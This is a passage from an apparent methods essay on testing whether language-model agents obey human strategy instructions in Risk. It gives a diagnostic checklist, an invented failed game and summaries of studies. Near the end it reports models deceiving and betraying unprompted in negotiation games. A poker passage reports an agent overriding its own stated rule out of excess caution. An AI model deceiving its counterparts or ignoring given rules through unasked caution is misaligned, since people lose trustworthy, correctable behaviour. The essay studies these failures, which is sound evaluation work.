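| 2. The translation was wrong | Compare the recorded constraint with the person's answer | The violation disappears when the tester corrects the constraint |
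| 3. The predicate was wrong | Run it on the person's own draft and on scripted agents that obey and disobey | It gives the wrong verdict on a known case |
| 4. The position made compliance impossible | Search the legal moves, or have a compliant scripted agent play on from earlier saved positions | The scripted agent fails too |
| 5. The agent lacked the skill | Order the exact move, and ask the agent about the board | It cannot make the move, or it misreads the position |
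| 6. The agent could comply and did not | Rerun the position with and without the instruction | It still breaks the instruction after passing the other checks |

Each check depends on the ones before it. For example, a tester cannot decide whether compliance was possible without knowing what the person wanted. The early checks also take less work because they need few or no new games.

A game can have several faults, so after correcting each one, the tester should score the game again and continue checking if the violation remains. The tester should also run the first three checks on a random sample of passes, because investigating only failures would miss mistakes that raised the score.

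### One failed game

Suppose an agent starts from the Purple draft and receives the player's own paragraph. The recorded constraint is "no troops on Red until black is eliminated". On turn four, the agent attacks Red A from Green D and captures it, and the program reports violations on turns four, five and six. (The game and its numbers are invented.)

The tester shows the player the board at the start of turn four and asks when the agent may enter Red. The player says "from turn five". The original instruction was only "for now", so it would be unfair to blame the agent for not knowing the exact turn. The tester adds it to the instruction and reruns turn four ten times. The agent still attacks Red in nine of those runs, so unclear wording was not the only problem.

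The translation was also wrong, because the player never made attacking Red depend on Black's elimination. Under the corrected constraint, "no attack on Red before turn five", the violations on turns five and six disappear, but the one on turn four remains. The new predicate correctly classifies two scripted agents, one that never attacks Red and one that always does.

The agent was able to comply, since no rule forces a player to attack. It also had a useful alternative in attacking Green C, where black had two troops next to the agent's eight on Green D. A scripted agent that attacks Green C from this position usually keeps Purple safe as well.

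The tester then orders the agent to attack only Green C, and the agent does so every time. But when the tester asks which turn it is, the agent answers "five" in eight of ten runs. Its prompt listed the earlier moves without numbering the turns. When the tester adds the turn number, the agent attacks Red in only one run of ten.

The agent therefore failed mostly because it lost count of the turns. The remaining attack might be disobedience, but one run in ten is too few to tell. If the agent had known the turn and still attacked Red nine times, disobedience would be the best explanation.

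An agent's answer may not match what it relied on while playing, so the rerun with the turn number is stronger evidence than the answer. A run with an irrelevant extra line would also serve as a control here.

### Failures of Constraints-of-Thought

Alrashedy and colleagues sort the failures of their planning method in Risk into three groups: wrong territories, constraints that are too restrictive, and vague input. The same checks, applied in the same order, explain their published examples in more detail.

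In one case where the method chose the wrong territories, the player wanted to "kick the other player off of purple e", then move to Red B and take that continent. The player put all 14 troops on Purple B, C and D, but the method put six on Purple A, five on Red B and three on Green B. It made a translation error by treating Red B, a later destination, as a starting point. The player had also misread the map. The link between Purple E and Red B runs only from Red to Purple, so even an agent that translated the strategy perfectly could not have taken the direct route.

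The example of a constraint that is too tight comes from a player who planned to start on Yellow because it gave access to everywhere else. The method put all 14 troops on Yellow D, but the player had put only three there and spread the other 11 over Green, Blue and Purple. "Start on Yellow" requires at least one troop on Yellow, which both drafts satisfy. Checking "place 14 troops on Yellow D" against the player's own draft would have exposed the mistake, because that draft fails it. However, the player didn't write where the other 11 troops went, so no translator could have recovered the whole placement from the text.

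In one case of vague input, the player wanted to use few countries and continents, hold at least one country in "at least 2 territories" (probably meaning continents), choose places with an arrow leading out, and avoid heavily occupied areas. The player chose Green E, Blue A and Yellow D. The method chose Yellow D and Green D, which are on two continents and both have an arrow leading out. Without the opponents' positions, readers cannot check whether the method avoided heavily occupied areas, but it did everything else the player asked. It counted as a failure because the player had chosen a different draft that also fitted the description.

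Small translation errors may be hard to notice from the play. In a test on 100 examples, Alrashedy and colleagues changed the troop counts in up to 30% of the extracted constraints, and the drafts moved only gradually further from the players' placements. That is good for a planner, but it means a tester can't assume that reasonable-looking play came from a correct translation. They did not test wrong continents, which would probably cause larger errors than wrong counts.

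### Knowing the rules and tracking the game

A tester might check an agent's skill by asking it to explain the rules. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, show why this is not enough. They studied a game in which companies race to develop AI, choosing each round between a slow, safe step and a fast, risky one. Before interpreting any choices, they questioned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game:

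| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model knew the rules but often could not use them to follow the game. A tester who asked only about the rules would have concluded that it had the necessary skill and might then have blamed its mistakes on disobedience.

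Larger models do much better. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and compared their answers with an exact simulator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, produced the next state without error 95.6% of the time, but this fell to 73.4% after five moves. It listed the legal moves completely and correctly 83.9% of the time, but only 15% in chess.

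Newer models would probably score higher still, and Risk software usually shows an agent the current board, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it. But an instruction can depend on more than the current board. To follow "attack black at most twice" or "trust grey until it breaks a promise", the agent has to remember earlier events. It also has to predict how each attack in a chain will change its borders.

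A tester should also separate misunderstanding from bad formatting. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the relevant facts but repeatedly put brackets in the wrong place, and those answers scored zero. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen used the requested format in only 32.1% of its responses, although they could still extract an answer from every one. In Risk, a misplaced bracket or a timeout could trigger a default move that the agent did not choose.

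### What a written plan can prove

Language models often write a plan before they move, but the plan may not explain the play. Ekne searched the plans from the 32-game championship for mentions of the winning goal of 65% of the territories. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won most of the games, mentioned it in 58.5% of its plans, Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.1%, Kimi K2.6 in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Across all four models, players gained an average of 5.19 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the goal and 4.08 on other turns.

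Ekne says this does not prove that mentioning the goal caused better play, and there are at least two other explanations. If the models wrote about equally many plans, Gemini wrote roughly 92% of those that mention the goal. The comparison between turns then largely compares Gemini with the other models, and Gemini may be better at attacking. It captured six or more territories on 38.7% of its turns, while no other model did so on more than 28.9%. Gemini also mentioned the goal more often when it held more territory, which may make further conquests easier.

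A better test would be to save the game partway through a turn, after the agent has written its plan, then delete the sentence about the goal from one copy and let the agent play on from both. If the moves stay the same, the sentence probably had little influence. The same test works for a sentence such as "we must stay off Red".

Poker offers more direct evidence about the steps between an instruction and a move. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three language models play Texas Hold'em and compared each decision with a simple rule based on the chance of winning the hand and the price of staying in. Some agents received a betting rule in their prompt. The figures are the shares of decisions that matched Wang's reference rule:

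| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Reason step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Betting rule included | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Including the rule did not reliably help. The differences in DeepSeek's results between prompts were not statistically significant, and the Flash-Lite agents with the rule did worst.

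However, the prompt told agents to "call or raise" when their chance of winning was high enough, while the reference rule in this comparison required a raise unless the decision was close. An agent that called with a strong hand could therefore obey its prompt and still be marked wrong. Some of the apparent disobedience may come from the scoring, the third cause in the table of checks.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang had agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of calling, the exact rule and their decision, so a program could check whether the decision followed from the agent's own figures. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it called because the hand seemed marginal.

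Of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% came from bad estimates, 33.4% from misapplying the rule and 28.8% from close decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules accounted for only 8.4%. When Haiku misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without adding reservations, cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. If an agent restates an instruction and then breaks it, a tester should therefore try firmer wording before concluding that the agent can't or won't comply.

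The agents nearly always carried out the decision they had written. When they stated it on a separate, labelled line, the action differed only 0.7% of the time for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek. When a program instead tried to extract Haiku's decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4%, because the prose often mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one. In Risk, a search for "attack Red" would similarly mistake "we could attack Red, but Black is the better target" for a decision to attack Red.

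It seems useful to have a Risk agent write three short lines before each attack: the instruction that applies, whether it permits the attack, and the decision. If the agent writes that attacking Red is forbidden and then decides to attack Red, it failed to apply the instruction when deciding. If it decides not to attack Red but the move attacks Red anyway, the error is in the execution or the software. Writing these lines may make the agent more careful, so the tester should also run games without them.

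### How far a pass carries

If the agent passes and the controls show that the instruction caused its behaviour, this is good evidence that it can follow similar instructions in similar games. The argument for expecting the same outside games is that Risk resembles other work in requiring a player to divide limited forces among places that all need them, keep to a plan over many turns, and adapt when opponents interfere. Tambwekar and colleagues point out that people use commander's intent in search and rescue and pandemic response, as well as in the armed forces.

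Constraints-of-Thought also gives some evidence that planning methods can transfer between fields. Alrashedy and colleagues used it to write code for three-dimensional designs and to answer mathematics and science questions, and it had the best accuracy on all three question sets. But those tasks had correct answers and didn't involve following a person's strategy, so the results do not show that an agent that follows a person's strategy in one field will do so in another.

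The first reason to doubt that these results apply to other settings is that the instructions are narrow. The dataset's form has only nine constraint templates, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested their translator on strategies collected outside such a study. Participants spent about ten minutes on each example and had nothing at stake. Someone directing a rescue would have more to lose, and would probably give instructions that fit no template, such as "don't alarm the residents".

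Risk also has fixed, published rules and a complete and accurate record of each game. In a rescue, reports arrive late or contradict one another, and people may disagree about whether a team entered a forbidden area or who sent it there. An agent that follows instructions when it can see every troop may do worse when it has to decide which reports to believe.

Another difficulty is that games permit conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. In the Cooperate to Compete games that O'Neill and colleagues matched to their human study, language models used deception in 20.2% of negotiations without being prompted to deceive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2%. The researchers say the game was enough to bring out deception and betrayal that models would refuse if asked directly. They see this as a weakness that safety tests based on direct requests could miss.

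The concern is reasonable, but deception in a game is hard to interpret. Deals were not binding under the rules, and the negotiation tool was named "Collude" in the prompt. A person who bluffs under such rules isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and the same may be true of a model. The experiments also don't include matching direct requests outside the game, so they don't measure how much difference the game makes.

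How an agent follows orders in a game is limited evidence of how it will act outside one. An agent that obeys "betray blue when it is weak" may refuse a similar order in a real negotiation, and most people would want it to. Similarly, one that obeys "keep every promise" in a game, where breaking a promise has minor consequences, may not keep its promises when more is at stake.

A failure may be better evidence than a pass of how an agent will behave outside the game, if the tester has established that the agent understood a simple rule, could see the whole board and had a reasonable alternative, but still broke the rule. Most real tasks would make compliance harder. However, the agent may have taken the instruction less seriously because it was only a game.

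### Tests that would narrow the doubt

The tester can redraw the links between territories, keep the instructions the same and see whether the agent still follows them. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) offers a small precedent, reporting that an agent still performed well on 32 new layouts of a game it had trained on. The positions should be unfamiliar too. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a test of whether models can work out a chess position from a list of moves. The test uses 10 million real games and a separate set of games made up of random legal moves, where shortcuts learned from common human positions are less useful. Risk positions reached by random legal moves could serve the same purpose, as long as the tester removes those in which the instruction makes no sense.

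**New wording and names.** Pham and colleagues asked 41 of their questions in two equivalent ways. Qwen changed its answer to 12 of them, but only three of those changes affected whether the answer was correct. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in their games with unrelated dictionary words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after five moves fell from 73.4% to 52.3%. It fell only to 64.3% with random strings, perhaps because they had no everyday meaning to confuse the model. A demanding Risk test would give the forbidden continent an inviting name, such as "Home", and check whether the agent still stays out.

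**Changed rules.** *Evolutionary Tabletop Game Design* (2023), a paper on generating new versions of Risk, raises the possibility that existing agents might not cope with changing rules. Language models may also play by the rules they expect instead of those they are given. One game that Świechowski and colleagues used lacked two rules that common sense would suggest, and the Gemini models played as if it had them, though Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out that they were missing when asked directly.

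Changing who wins ties in Risk would test this. Suppose the instruction is "attack whenever you are more likely than not to win", and the agent has two troops next to an enemy territory with one. Only one of its troops can fight, so each side rolls one die. Under the normal rules, the attacker wins 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or 42%, so the agent should hold back. If the attacker wins ties, it wins 21 of 36, or 58%, so the agent should attack. An agent that holds back in both versions has probably kept using the old rule.

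To find out how much the game setting matters, the tester can keep the map, numbers and dice but describe, for example, territories as delivery zones, troops as crews and opponents as rival firms. Pham and colleagues tried eight stories for their AI race, all with the same rules. Qwen never chose the risky step in one story, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others. This shows only that Qwen's output depended on the story. It doesn't show that Qwen weighed the risks differently, because Qwen had failed the questions about the state of the game.

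For Risk, instructions about promises and deception would be the most informative to test this way. If an agent told to keep its word keeps it with rival firms but not with rival armies, the tester should not use its record in one setting to predict its behavior in the other.

In all these tests, compliance could fall because the new version is harder for the agent to play. To check for this, the tester should repeat the questions about the board and run the win-only agent again on each version. If the agent still reads the board correctly and wins about as often as before, but breaks more instructions, the change has probably affected its obedience more than its skill.
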